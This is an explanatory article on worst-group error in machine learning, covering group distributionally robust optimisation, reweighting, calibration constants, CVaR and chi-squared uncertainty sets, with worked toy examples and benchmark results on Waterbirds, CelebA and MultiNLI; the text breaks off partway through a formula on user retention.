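# Worst-group performance and distributionally robust training: when reweighting hard or underrepresented data makes models fairer

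## What is worst-group error, and why does ordinary training neglect some groups?

A machine-learning model's worst-group error is its error on the part of the population it handles least well, which can be far higher than its average error. A speech recogniser that makes few mistakes overall may still make many for people with a minority accent, and a program that reads chest X-rays may do well in one hospital and poorly in another. Ordinary training minimises average error, so it does nothing in particular to prevent this. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a family of training methods designed to reduce worst-case error instead, in effect by giving more weight to examples that are hard or scarce. Whether that makes a model fairer depends a good deal on why it did badly on the group.

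A model takes an input, such as a photograph of a bird, and guesses its label, such as the species. The guess depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and training searches for parameters that give good guesses on examples with known labels. A loss function scores each guess. Squared loss is the square of the difference between guess and label; zero-one loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so its average is the error rate. The model's risk is its expected loss over the whole population. Nobody can observe the whole population, so ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training examples, which is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Developers then check the model on a test set of examples not used in training.

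When a population is divided into groups, a group with share α of the data and risk R contributes α × R to the overall risk. The worst-group risk is the largest R of any group. A group with 1% of the data can therefore add at most one percentage point to the overall error rate, even if the model gets every member wrong. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) named the combination of high overall accuracy and low accuracy for a minority "representation disparity". They noted that this disparity can grow, because users who get poor results may leave, and the next round of training then has even less data from them.

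A group can be demographic, or it can combine an attribute with the correct label, as in "waterbirds photographed on land". Worst-group error depends on which groups are compared. In a clinical example from *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across groups in the recorded metadata, but from 0.61 to 0.92 across groups that an automated search found. Part of the wider range may come from differences in the share of positive cases, which varied from 8% to 61% across the discovered groups.

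### One number for two groups

A very small example shows why minimising the average neglects a minority. Group A makes up 90% of the data, and all its members have the target 0. Group B makes up 10%, and all its members have the target 1. The model is a single number θ, which serves as the guess for everybody, and the loss is squared. Group A's loss is then θ², group B's is (1 − θ)², and ERM minimises

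0.9θ² + 0.1(1 − θ)².

The derivative is 1.8θ − 0.2(1 − θ), which is zero at θ = 0.1. Group A has a loss of 0.01 and group B a loss of 0.81, for an average of 0.09.

The minimax choice is the θ that minimizes the larger of the two losses. Raising θ from 0.1 lowers B's loss and raises A's until both equal 0.25 at θ = 0.5. Beyond that, A's loss is the larger one and keeps rising, so the minimax choice is θ = 0.5. Compared with θ = 0.1, the worst-group loss falls from 0.81 to 0.25, and the average loss rises from 0.09 to 0.25.

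Even with a billion examples in the same proportions, ERM still gives θ = 0.1. Counting each example from B nine times gives both groups equal weight, and ordinary averaging then arrives at 0.5. The answer also depends on the loss. With the absolute difference instead of the square, ERM would pick the median of the data, which is 0, and B would have no influence. Hashimoto and colleagues also observed this with two groups at −1 and 1, where the best guess under absolute loss is the larger group's value whenever the sizes differ.

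*On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing* (Słowik and Bottou, 2022) shows the same pattern in a slightly more realistic model, a linear classifier, which separates two classes with one straight line. The population has a majority and a minority. The ERM line classifies 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority correctly, while the DRO line classifies 83% of the majority and 82% of the minority correctly. Both lines come from the same type of model and the same data, so the difference is due entirely to the objective. The minority gains 24 points and the majority loses 14, so overall accuracy falls unless the minority is more than about 37% of the population.

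Equalising the two groups here satisfies two distinct ideas of fairness. Minimax fairness holds that a model should make the worst-off group's error as low as possible. Hashimoto and colleagues linked it to the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which favours the arrangement that is best for the worst-off. Parity requires some rate to be equal across groups. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, listed several versions, including demographic parity (the model's output is independent of group membership) and equalised odds (groups have equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates). The two ideas can easily conflict. A model with error rates of 30% and 30% satisfies parity, while one with 10% and 20% violates it but is better by the minimax standard. Pfohl and colleagues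 also showed that even the best possible model will usually perform unequally when the groups' data differ. People disagree about which standard should take priority.

### Four reasons for a high group error

In the θ example, B's high error has one visible cause, but in real cases the causes are harder to identify. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits each group's expected error into three terms. Variance is the error that comes from which examples happened to be in the training sample. Bias is the gap between the model's typical prediction and the best possible one. Noise is the error that even the best possible prediction would make from the available inputs. Roughly, variance corresponds to having too few examples, bias to a pattern that conflicts with the majority's, and noise to outcomes that are hard to predict. A fourth cause, reliance on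 a spurious correlation, can show up as either bias or variance. Reweighting, which multiplies the loss of some examples by a larger factor, affects each of these four causes differently.

A group with few examples gives the model little to learn from, and its error should fall as more of its data is added. Reweighting makes the existing examples count for more but adds no information. Chen and colleagues recommended collecting new data in such cases. However, a group's small size is weak evidence that size is causing its error. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025), Alloula, Jones and colleagues fine-tuned models on eleven training sets of equal size, in which a group's share rose from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model did equally well on old patients whether or not it had seen any during fine-tuning, but a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if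 it had seen none of them. Neither a group's scarcity in the earlier training data nor its poor starting accuracy reliably predicted which groups would benefit from a larger share. In a similar experiment in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), the gap between groups stayed roughly constant on every dataset as the minority's share of the training set fell to zero.

The θ example isolates a conflict between groups. The two groups need different answers, and the model is too simple to give both. Reweighting moves the compromise between them, so any improvement for B makes A worse. A more flexible model can sometimes avoid the compromise. If the inputs revealed group membership, a model that used them could answer 0 for A and 1 for B and have zero loss. Chen and colleagues regard the failure to fit both groups as typical of linear models, which often approximate a curved pattern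 well only in one region.

A spurious correlation is a link between an attribute and the label that holds in the training data but not where people use the model. Chest X-ray classifiers, for instance, have picked up on physical features of the scanner and then failed at new hospitals, a case that Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) cite in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*. Models tend to take such a shortcut when it is easier to learn than the intended task. The errors then fall on the groups for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. This is the most promising case for reweighting. Suppose that each combination of attribute and label carries equal total weight. The attribute then no longer predicts the label in the weighted data, and relying on it stops lowering the loss. The majority need not lose much either, because the genuine features work for everybody.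 (Very large networks can defeat the remedy by fitting every example anyway.)

Noise is the source of high error that reweighting is least likely to fix. If half of B's members in the θ example had the target −1 and half had 1, with nothing to tell them apart, the best guess for B would be 0, the same as for A. B's loss would then be 1, and no weighting could lower it. More generally, Chen and colleagues proved that when two groups differ in noise, their errors can be equal in expectation only if someone measures additional variables or makes the predictions worse than they need to be. Słowik and Bottou warned that a group with inherently poor data will dominate the worst-case objective, so that small gains for it make results much worse for everyone else.

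Wrong labels are even more harmful with reweighting, because giving a group more weight also gives its mislabelled examples more weight. Waterbirds, one of the standard test sets in the field, contains mislabelled examples, as *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) notes. How much wrong labels harm a group also depends on how easily the model can distinguish the groups. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports experiments on several sets of medical images that simulated under-diagnosis, in which the training data record some of one group's positive cases as negative. When the model could not easily distinguish the groups, the accuracy of the under-diagnosed group did not fall significantly, because the model mostly learned the correct rule from the other group. The easier the groups were to tell apart,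 the more the under-diagnosed group suffered. Noise in the inputs can also cause unequal errors by itself. It flattens a fitted line towards the overall average, and *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) shows that the resulting errors are largest for small groups and for groups far from that average.

To distinguish some of these causes, Słowik and Bottou advise first training the model on each group alone to find the best performance it can reach there. In the original θ example, each group alone has a loss of zero, so the problem is conflict between the groups. In the noisy version, B alone still has a loss of 1, and DRO can't help until someone improves the data.

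### Three standard test sets

Much of the evidence on worst-group training comes from three datasets that Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) used in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. These datasets are still standard. For example, *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) tests a new method on all three.

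Waterbirds is an artificial dataset that Sagawa and colleagues made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. The task is to tell the two kinds of bird apart, and bird type and background together define four groups. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so there are enough examples of the rare combinations to measure the error on them.

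CelebA contains photographs of celebrities. The task is to classify hair as blond or dark, and the groups combine hair colour with gender. About 24% of the women in the training set are blond, but only 2% of the men are, so a model that answers "dark" for every man is right for 98% of them.

In MultiNLI, a language task, the model must decide whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it, or does neither. Each of the six groups combines one of these three labels with the presence or absence of a negation word (nobody, no, never or nothing) in the second sentence. In the training set, 76% of the pairs with a negation word are contradictions, compared with 30% of the rest.

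The table lists the smallest group in each training set and the test accuracy that Sagawa and colleagues obtained by training standard image and language networks with ERM.

| Test set | Smallest group | Size of that group | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 56 of 4,795 | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 1,387 of 162,770 | 94.8% | 41.1% |
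| MultiNLI | Entailment with a negation word | 1,521 of 206,175 | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Each of the smallest groups makes up around 1% of its training set, so errors on it barely change the average. A model that misclassified every blond man would lose less than one point of average accuracy on data with the same proportions. Only CelebA's groups involve a trait of people, and its task, classifying hair colour, has little practical importance. Results on these datasets are therefore at best indirect evidence about fairness in lending or medicine.

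Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI also don't test quite the same thing. Bell and colleagues compared an ERM model with one that weighted each example inversely to the size of its group, and measured how much better the reweighted model explained the worst group's test labels. On their logarithmic scale, the advantage was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, which suggests that spurious correlation is a large part of the difficulty in both. For MultiNLI it was −0.15, so the reweighted model did slightly worse. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) likewise classed MultiNLI as a case of attribute imbalance (sentences with negation words are rare) rather than spurious correlation. A method that works on Waterbirds and CelebA may therefore fail on MultiNLI because the low accuracy there has another cause.

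## How does training for the worst group work when group labels are known?

When every training example has a group label, a developer can measure each group's loss separately and train against the largest one. Group DRO does this. Write R_g(θ) for the risk of group g under a model with parameters θ. Group DRO looks for the θ that minimises

max over g of R_g(θ).

DRO minimises the worst expected loss over a chosen set of data distributions, called the uncertainty set. In group DRO, this set contains every mixture of the groups. A mixture gives each group g a weight q_g, the weights add up to 1, and the expected loss is the weighted average of the group risks. An average can't exceed its largest member, so for any given model the worst mixture puts all its weight on the group with the highest risk. At θ = 0.1 in the example from the previous section, A has a loss of 0.01 and B a loss of 0.81.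 An even mixture of the two has a loss of 0.41, and no mixture is worse than B alone. Minimising the worst loss over all mixtures is therefore the same as minimising the highest group risk. If several groups tie for the highest risk, all mixtures of them are equally bad. Such ties are common at the solution, as at θ = 0.5 in the example, where both losses are 0.25.

### The algorithm, step by step

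Sagawa and colleagues introduced an algorithm for group DRO that keeps a running weight for each group and updates the weights and the model in turn. In its simplest form, one round has four steps:

1. Measure the current loss of each group.
2. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size.
3. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Change the parameters by a gradient step that lowers the weighted loss.

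In the θ example, the weighted loss is q_A θ² + q_B (1 − θ)², and its gradient simplifies to 2(θ − q_B). For fixed weights, the best θ therefore equals B's weight, and a step with a learning rate of 0.25 moves θ halfway there. Suppose training starts from the ERM solution, with θ = 0.1, weights of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, and η = 1. (Implementations usually start with equal weights, which are already the right answer in this example.) The first round multiplies A's weight by e^0.01 ≈ 1.01 and B's by e^0.81 ≈ 2.25, which gives 0.909 and 0.225. Dividing by their sum makes B's weight 0.198. θ then moves halfway from 0.1 to 0.198.

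| Round | Loss of A | Loss of B | New weight of B | New θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.810 | 0.198 | 0.149 |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.724 | 0.333 | 0.241 |
| 3 | 0.058 | 0.576 | 0.456 | 0.348 |

θ reaches 0.5 in the fifth round, overshoots to about 0.54, and then settles at 0.5. The overshoot happens because a group's weight depends on the sum of all its past losses. B did badly for several rounds, and it keeps the extra weight until A has done worse for a while.

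An older algorithm picked the worst group at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. The θ example suggests why. If each step moves θ halfway towards the target of whichever group is currently worse off, θ ends up alternating between 1/3 and 2/3.

In practice, training uses samples, so it can only estimate the group losses. Sagawa and colleagues' version picks a group at random, draws one example from it, updates that group's weight, and scales the gradient step by the new weight. This takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) describes a variant that draws ordinary batches from the whole dataset. It multiplies each example's gradient by its group's weight divided by the group's share of the data, and updates the group weights only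 every few steps. With equal weights in the θ example, the factor is 5 for an example from B and about 0.56 for one from A, a ratio of nine to one.

Cairney-Leeming and colleagues also point out a conflict with differential privacy, a guarantee that nobody can tell from a model whether a particular person's data went into it. Private training limits how much any one example can change the model, which can cancel the extra weight for a small group. Their method draws more examples from the groups with high weights instead of multiplying gradients, and adjusts the limit for each group.

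### How many examples does it need?

The algorithm resembles a game in which one player picks θ to lower the weighted loss and the other picks the weights to raise it. If the losses are convex (bowl-shaped, so any flat point is a global minimum), the theory of such games gives guarantees. The trained model here is the average of θ over all steps. Its error is usually measured as the gap between its worst-group risk and the lowest that any model of that type can reach.

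For m groups and T steps, Sagawa and colleagues proved that the expected error is at most proportional to m√(log m / T). Reaching an error of ε therefore takes on the order of m² log m / ε² examples, so doubling the number of groups roughly quadruples the requirement. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, traced this requirement to the random choice of groups. Each group comes up only once in m steps on average, so its loss has to count m times as much when it does, which makes the updates very noisy. Drawing one example from every group in each round avoids the problem and reduces the total to the order of m log m / ε².

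Soma, Gatmiry and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, instead draw groups according to the current weights, so that groups with high losses supply more of the data. They also proved that any algorithm needs at least on the order of m / ε² examples. The intuition is that at least one of the m groups will receive no more than about an equal share of the examples, and fewer than about 1 / ε² examples from that group are too few to tell whether its loss is higher by ε.

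Zhang and colleagues found a gap in the proof that the algorithms reach this limit. The proof covers group weights fixed in advance, but which group is worst depends on the model that training produces. If half of all training runs give a model that is bad for A and the other half give one that is bad for B, neither group looks very badly off on average, yet every model fails one of them. Zhang and colleagues kept the idea of drawing groups by weight, changed the rule for updating the weights, and proved a bound of order m log m / ε² that holds with high probability. This is within a factor of log m of the limit, so the practical conclusion hardly changes: the number of samples needed can grow roughly in proportion to the number of groups, not with its square.

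In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization over Decentralized Networks*, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2026) extended these results to data held on separate machines that communicate only over a network, and proved an error of order √(log m / T). Another extension, *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization*, examines whether less data is needed when it is collected mainly from the most difficult groups.

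The guarantees are much weaker for neural networks, whose losses aren't convex. The convergence analysis in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), for example, assumes only that the group losses are smooth. It shows that training approaches a nearly stationary point, where a smoothed version of the objective is almost flat, but that point need not be close to the best one. The bounds of Zhang and colleagues also assume fresh examples at every step, whereas network training goes through the same examples many times. When examples are reused, group DRO controls the worst group's training loss, which can be far below its test loss.

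### Is group DRO just reweighting?

In the θ example, the algorithm ends with equal weights for A and B. Somebody who had known this in advance could have skipped DRO and used ordinary training on reweighted data. Słowik and Bottou asked how far this holds in general. Their version of the problem includes a calibration constant r_g for each group, a number to subtract from the group's loss before comparing it with the others:

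minimise, over θ, max over g of (R_g(θ) − r_g).

Setting all the constants to zero gives plain group DRO.

Their main theorem is that, if the group losses are differentiable, every local solution of this problem is a stationary point of ordinary training on some fixed mixture of the groups. A local solution is a model that no small change improves, and a stationary point is one where the gradient of the group-weighted loss is zero.

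The proof represents the gradient of each group's loss at the DRO solution as an arrow from the origin, pointing in the direction in which that loss rises fastest. The weighted averages of the arrowheads fill out a shape, which for three groups is usually a triangle. If the origin lies inside the shape or on its edge, some weighted average of the gradients is zero, and its weights are the mixture. If the origin lies outside, a plane separates it from the shape, so all the arrows point to the same side. A small step in the opposite direction then lowers every group's loss, including the largest. But no small change improves a local solution, so the origin can't lie outside. Subtracting a constant from a group's loss leaves its gradient unchanged, so the constants don't affect the argument. Słowik and Bottou also extended the result to infinite sets of distributions under some technical conditions,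 which hold more easily when the data are bounded.

With convex losses, a stationary point is a global minimum, so ordinary training with the right weights does find the DRO solution. Without convexity it may not. Słowik and Bottou give a counterexample with one parameter w and two groups whose losses are

C₁(w) = tanh(1 + w) + εw² and C₂(w) = tanh(1 − w) + εw²,

where ε is tiny and tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The larger of the two losses is lowest at w = 0, where both are about 0.76. The even mixture is flat at that point, as the theorem requires, but the point is a local maximum of the mixture. At w = 3, leaving the ε terms aside, the losses are about 1.00 and −0.96, so their average is close to zero. Ordinary training on the mixture therefore rolls away from the DRO solution towards a model that sacrifices one group. Other weights don't help, because both losses curve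 downwards at w = 0 and so does every mixture of them.

It is unclear how much this matters for real networks. Słowik and Bottou expect the problem to disappear in very large models, since training them tends to follow paths where the loss is flat or curves upwards, but they say this needs more evidence. They also argue that algorithms which alternate between training on a mixture and adjusting its weights would not find solutions of this kind. Even where suitable weights exist, weighting groups inversely to their size is only a guess at them. Finding them means solving the DRO problem, as Sagawa and colleagues observed, so the equivalence doesn't make reweighting an easier substitute.

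Conversely, any local minimum of ordinary training on a mixture of the groups is also a local solution of a calibrated DRO problem. If we set each group's calibration constant r_g to its loss at that minimum, every difference R_g − r_g is zero there. A nearby model could reduce the largest difference only by lowering every group's loss. This would also lower the mixture's loss, which is impossible at a local minimum.

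In the θ example, ERM on the original data gives θ = 0.1, which neglects B. Calibrated DRO gives the same solution if the constants are 0.01 for A and 0.81 for B, since a loss of 0.81 then counts as normal for B. The term "distributionally robust" therefore implies little about how a model treats a minority unless one also knows the constants.

### A noisy group can take all the weight

Leaving the constants at zero is also a choice, and sometimes a bad one. Suppose A's targets in the θ example still average 0 but now vary unpredictably, with variance v. A's loss becomes θ² + v, and no choice of θ can remove v. B's loss is still (1 − θ)². The two losses are equal at θ = (1 − v)/2, which is the DRO solution for v up to 1. ERM stays at θ = 0.1, because adding a constant to the average loss doesn't move its minimum.

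| Variance in A | DRO solution | DRO losses (A, B) | ERM losses (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | θ = 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.01, 0.81 |
| 0.5 | θ = 0.25 | 0.56, 0.56 | 0.51, 0.81 |
| 1 | θ = 0 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.01, 0.81 |

The best θ for fixed weights equals B's weight, so B's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and then to zero. With a variance of 1, group DRO trains on the majority alone. Compared with ERM, it lowers A's loss by 0.01 and raises B's by 0.19. B's loss is higher under group DRO than under ERM whenever the variance is above 0.8. If the noise were in B instead, with a variance of 1, the solution would be θ = 1, and A's loss would rise from 0.01 under ERM to 1 under group DRO.

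*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a similar example. One group always has the value 0.1, and the other is a fair coin flip between 0 and 1. The model has to guess either 0.3 or 0.6, with squared loss. Guessing 0.3 gives an average loss of 0.04 for the predictable group and 0.29 for the coin-flip group, while guessing 0.6 gives 0.25 and 0.26. DRO chooses 0.6 because its worst-group loss is slightly lower. Compared with guessing 0.3, this reduces the coin-flip group's loss by 0.03 but increases the predictable group's loss by 0.21.

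### Subtracting each group's best loss

An obvious remedy is to compare each group's risk with the lowest risk that any model of the same type could reach on that group. The difference is the group's regret, or excess risk. Agarwal and Zhang proposed minimising the largest regret instead of the largest risk. In calibrated DRO, this means setting r_g to the group's best achievable loss, which is also the basic choice that Słowik and Bottou recommend. In the noisy θ example, A's best loss is v and B's is 0, so the regrets are θ² and (1 − θ)² regardless of the noise, and the solution returns to θ = 0.5. In the coin-flip case, minimising the largest regret gives a guess of 0.3.

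The best achievable loss is unknown, and it is especially hard to estimate for small groups. A model trained on a few dozen examples will usually do worse than the best possible one, so the constant is too high and training treats part of the group's avoidable error as unavoidable. If developers took B's best loss to be 0.2 when it is 0, the calibrated solution would move from θ = 0.5 to θ = 0.4, and B's loss would rise from 0.25 to 0.36. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) shows that errors in the estimated best losses increase the solution's error by at most twice the largest estimation error, after any weighting of the groups. When a group is small, Słowik and Bottou suggest adding data from the other groups, with a weight tuned to give the best results on the small group.

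Even with perfect estimates, regret isn't always the better criterion. Agarwal and Zhang give an example with three candidate models and two groups:

| Model | Risk in group 1 | Risk in group 2 | Largest risk | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Third | just over 0.5 | 0.4 | just over 0.5 | just over 0.5 |

Minimising regret selects the second model, and plain DRO selects the third. Agarwal and Zhang regard the third as arguably the right choice, because it is almost as good as the second for group 1 and far better for group 2. Minimising regret favours the second because regret for group 1 is measured against the first model, which is perfect for group 1 but useless for group 2, and no acceptable compromise can come close to that standard.

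Minimising the worst regret can also be computationally hard. *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) deals with several labelled data sources and an unlabelled target population. In that setting, the problem can become NP-hard when prior knowledge limits which mixtures are plausible, which means that no efficient general method is known. Słowik and Bottou mention an option that requires less computation, which is to set each group's constant to the variance of its target. DRO then maximises the smallest amount of variance that the model explains in any group. This needs no extra training, but it makes allowance for all variation in the target, including variation that a good model could predict.

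Zhang and colleagues address the same problem without calibration constants. They minimize the average risk of the k worst groups, so a single group whose risk can't be reduced doesn't take all the weight, but the worst group also no longer has full priority.

A more ambitious goal is a single predictor that comes close to the best achievable loss on every group at once. This is impossible in the θ example, because the same number has to be used for everybody. It becomes possible when the inputs show which groups an example belongs to and the predictor can be more complex than the models it has to match. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) gives an algorithm that does this for very large collections of overlapping groups, using repeated rounds of ordinary weighted training. The number of examples it needs grows with the complexity of the groups plus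 that of the models, divided by ε². Here ε limits each group's excess risk multiplied by the group's share of the population, so the guarantee is weakest for the smallest groups. For a group with a share of 1%, an ε of 0.001 still allows an excess risk of 0.1.

### Adjusting for group size

Another problem with small groups calls for the opposite correction. A model can fit a few dozen examples closely without learning much about the group, so a small group's training loss tends to understate its test loss. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant. With C = 2, the smallest group in Waterbirds, which has 56 examples, gets an extra 0.27, while a group of 3,500 gets an extra 0.03. In terms of calibration, this adjustment is a negative constant that raises the group's weight.

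The formula comes from general theory about how overfitting depends on sample size. C has to be tuned, which Sagawa and colleagues did using worst-group accuracy on held-out data. On Waterbirds, C = 2 worked best, while C = 4 helped the small groups but hurt the large ones. The adjustment raised worst-group test accuracy by 5.9 points on Waterbirds and by 1.1 points on CelebA, where overfitting differed less between the groups.

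If a group is both small and noisy, its noise is a reason to subtract a constant from its loss, but its size is a reason to add one. With few examples, it is also hard to tell how much of the error is noise, and no formula gives the right constant.

In earlier analyses, the guarantee for every group, even the largest, depended on the size of the smallest. Zhang and colleagues multiply each group's risk by a scale factor and use larger batches for groups with more data. As a group grows, the bound on its excess risk then shrinks almost as fast as it would if the group were alone, until its size reaches about the square of the smallest group's. Extra data beyond that point doesn't improve the bound. If the smallest group has 56 examples, the limit is about 3,136.

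### Who decides what is acceptable?

Słowik and Bottou prove that for every DRO problem there is a mixture of the groups that corresponds to its solution. The mixture changes with the constants, the loss function and the list of groups, so the theorems don't support the hope that one unbiased dataset would remove a model's bias. In the θ example with constants of zero, the right mixture of A and B is 50:50 without noise, 75:25 with a noise variance of 0.5, and 100:0 with a variance of 1. With other constants, any mixture can be the right one. Słowik and Bottou conclude that DRO moves the problem into the details of its formulation. Choosing the constants means deciding which losses are acceptable for which groups, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

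The list of groups matters just as much. Suppose that a tenth of group B, or 1% of the population, has the target 2 instead of 1. If these people count as part of B, group DRO gives θ ≈ 0.59 and A has a loss of about 0.35. If they count as a separate group, the solution is θ = 1, where A and the new group each have a loss of 1 and the rest of B has a loss of zero. The population and the algorithm are the same in both cases. The second result is better under plain minimax fairness once the new group is listed, but that criterion doesn't determine which groups should be listed.

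Słowik and Bottou therefore see group DRO as a limited tool for building one system that works almost as well for each group as a system made for that group alone. The separate training runs they recommend for diagnosis also show whether DRO is worth using, since it can't do better for a group than a model trained only for that group. Lowering performance for the other groups to the level of the worst can even hurt the worst group. A voice assistant that works badly for everyone may never reach the market, and companies may then lose interest in building one that understands minority accents.

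If the separate results are acceptable as a set, the developers use them as the calibration constants and train a single model with DRO, often a larger one than any single group would need. They then release the model on a trial basis and examine the cases where it does worst. If those cases share a trait that nobody had listed, the developers add a group for it and start again.

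## How can training protect groups that nobody has labelled?

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and developers often have none. In the United States, lenders may not ask loan applicants about race except to show that they comply with anti-discrimination rules (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020, *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*). Developers of a speech recogniser usually have no record of its users' accents and may not know in advance which groups will need protection. They may still be able to specify a minimum group size, as a fraction α of the data. Several methods need only α, and try to protect every group at least that large.

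### The worst α of examples

If α is 0.1 and 1,000 training examples are sorted from highest to lowest loss, the worst tenth is the first 100. No group of 100 examples can have a higher average loss than these. A group of 300 can't have a higher average than the first 300, and that average is no higher than the average of the first 100, because the other 200 have equal or smaller losses. The average loss over the worst tenth is therefore an upper limit on the average loss of every group with at least a tenth of the data, whoever belongs to it.

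The average loss over the fraction α of examples with the highest loss is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α. Minimising it is a form of DRO whose uncertainty set contains every reweighting of the data that gives no example more than 1/α times its normal weight. The worst such reweighting puts the maximum weight on those highest-loss examples and none on the rest.

There is an equivalent formula, called the dual form, that needs no sorting:

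CVaR = min over η of { η + (1/α) × E[(loss − η)₊] }.

Here E is the average over all the data, and (x)₊ is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. For any threshold η, every loss is at most η plus its excess over η. The average excess among the worst α of examples is at most the average excess over all the data, divided by α, so the expression in braces is never below CVaR. If η is the loss at the edge of the worst α, all of the excess lies within the worst α and the expression equals CVaR, so the formula holds. A developer can therefore search for the model and the threshold at the same time. Examples with losses below η don't affect a training step, and those above it each get weight 1/α.

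In the earlier θ example, A has 90% of the data and the target 0, and B has 10% and the target 1. When θ is below 0.5, every member of B has a higher loss than every member of A, so with α = 0.1 the worst tenth, meaning the tenth of the data with the highest loss, is exactly B. When θ is above 0.5, the worst tenth consists of members of A. CVaR is lowest at θ = 0.5, which is also the group DRO solution, so minimizing CVaR reaches that solution without group labels.

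CVaR works this well because everyone in a group has the same loss. Suppose instead that half of A has the target 0.5 and half has −0.5, with nothing to tell them apart. At θ = 0.25, the members of B and the members of A with the target −0.5 all have a loss of 0.75² ≈ 0.56. Raising θ further would help B but increase the loss of the worst tenth, which would now come from A, so training stops there. Group DRO would go on to θ = 0.375, where both groups have an average loss of 0.39. CVaR still helps B, whose loss under ERM is 0.81, but part of its protection goes to members of the majority with high losses.

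Setting α too large leaves small groups without a guarantee, while setting it too small hurts accuracy because only a few examples take part in each training step. *Alpha and Prejudice* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to estimate the size of a sensitive group without learning who belongs to it. Each person flips a coin and, on tails, answers truthfully whether they are a member. On heads, they flip again and answer yes for heads and no for tails. A single answer therefore reveals little about the person who gave it. If α is the group's share of the population, the expected share of yes answers is 1/4 + α/2, so 30% yes answers would put the group's share at about 10%.

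### The chi-squared version

Hashimoto and colleagues used a different uncertainty set, partly because it is easy to optimise and partly because it worked better in their tests than similar sets. It contains all distributions whose chi-squared divergence from the data is at most r, the radius. If a distribution multiplies the weight of each example by a factor h, which averages 1, then its chi-squared divergence is the average of (h − 1)².

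The dual form resembles that of CVaR. The average of h² is at most 1 + r, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the worst-case loss to

η + √(1 + r) × √E[(loss − η)₊²]

for any η, with equality for the best one. (Hashimoto and colleagues' published formula has √(1 + 2r), which makes the bound looser.) Again, losses below the threshold don't count. Above it, an example's influence grows in proportion to its excess, whereas CVaR treats all of them alike. In practice, Hashimoto and colleagues fix η, train the model on the squared excess losses, and search for the η that gives the lowest bound.

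Their Proposition 2 gives a radius of (1/α − 1)² to cover every group with a share of at least α. For α = 0.1, the radius is 81. The proof applies to groups with at most half of the data. For such a group, h can't exceed 1/α, so (h − 1)² can't exceed (1/α − 1)², and neither can its average.

That is much more than necessary, because h can't be 10 everywhere if its average is 1. Since h is at most 1/α and averages 1, the average of h² is at most 1/α. The divergence is the average of h² minus 1, so it is at most 1/α − 1, which is 9 for α = 0.1. A group that doesn't overlap with the rest of the population reaches this limit. In that case h is 10 for a tenth of the data and 0 elsewhere, so the divergence, which is also the average of (h − 1)², is 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 × 1 = 9.

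The proposition still holds with a radius of 81, but that radius is larger than necessary. By the same calculation, a radius of r covers every slice of the data with a share of at least 1/(1 + r), so a radius of 9 covers slices as small as 10%, and a radius of 81 covers slices as small as 1.2%. A developer who wanted to protect groups of 10% would end up protecting every 1.2% slice too, including chance collections of hard or mislabelled examples. The gap is wider for smaller groups. The smallest group in one of Li and colleagues' datasets makes up 2.74% of the data, and the formula gives it a radius of about 1,260 when 35.5 would be enough. Li and colleagues attribute the low accuracy of chi-squared DRO in their experiments to the large radius.

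CVaR gives a tighter bound than either. Its weights h never exceed 1/α, so the average of h² is at most 1/α, and all of its distributions lie inside the chi-squared ball of radius 1/α − 1. The worst group's loss is therefore at most the CVaR, which is at most the chi-squared bound.

### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto and colleagues wanted to protect unlabelled groups because they expected neglect to feed on itself. In their model of a service, each group k has λ users in a given round and a risk R under the current model. A fraction ν(R) of them stay, and b new ones arrive, so the next round has

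λ × ν(R) + b

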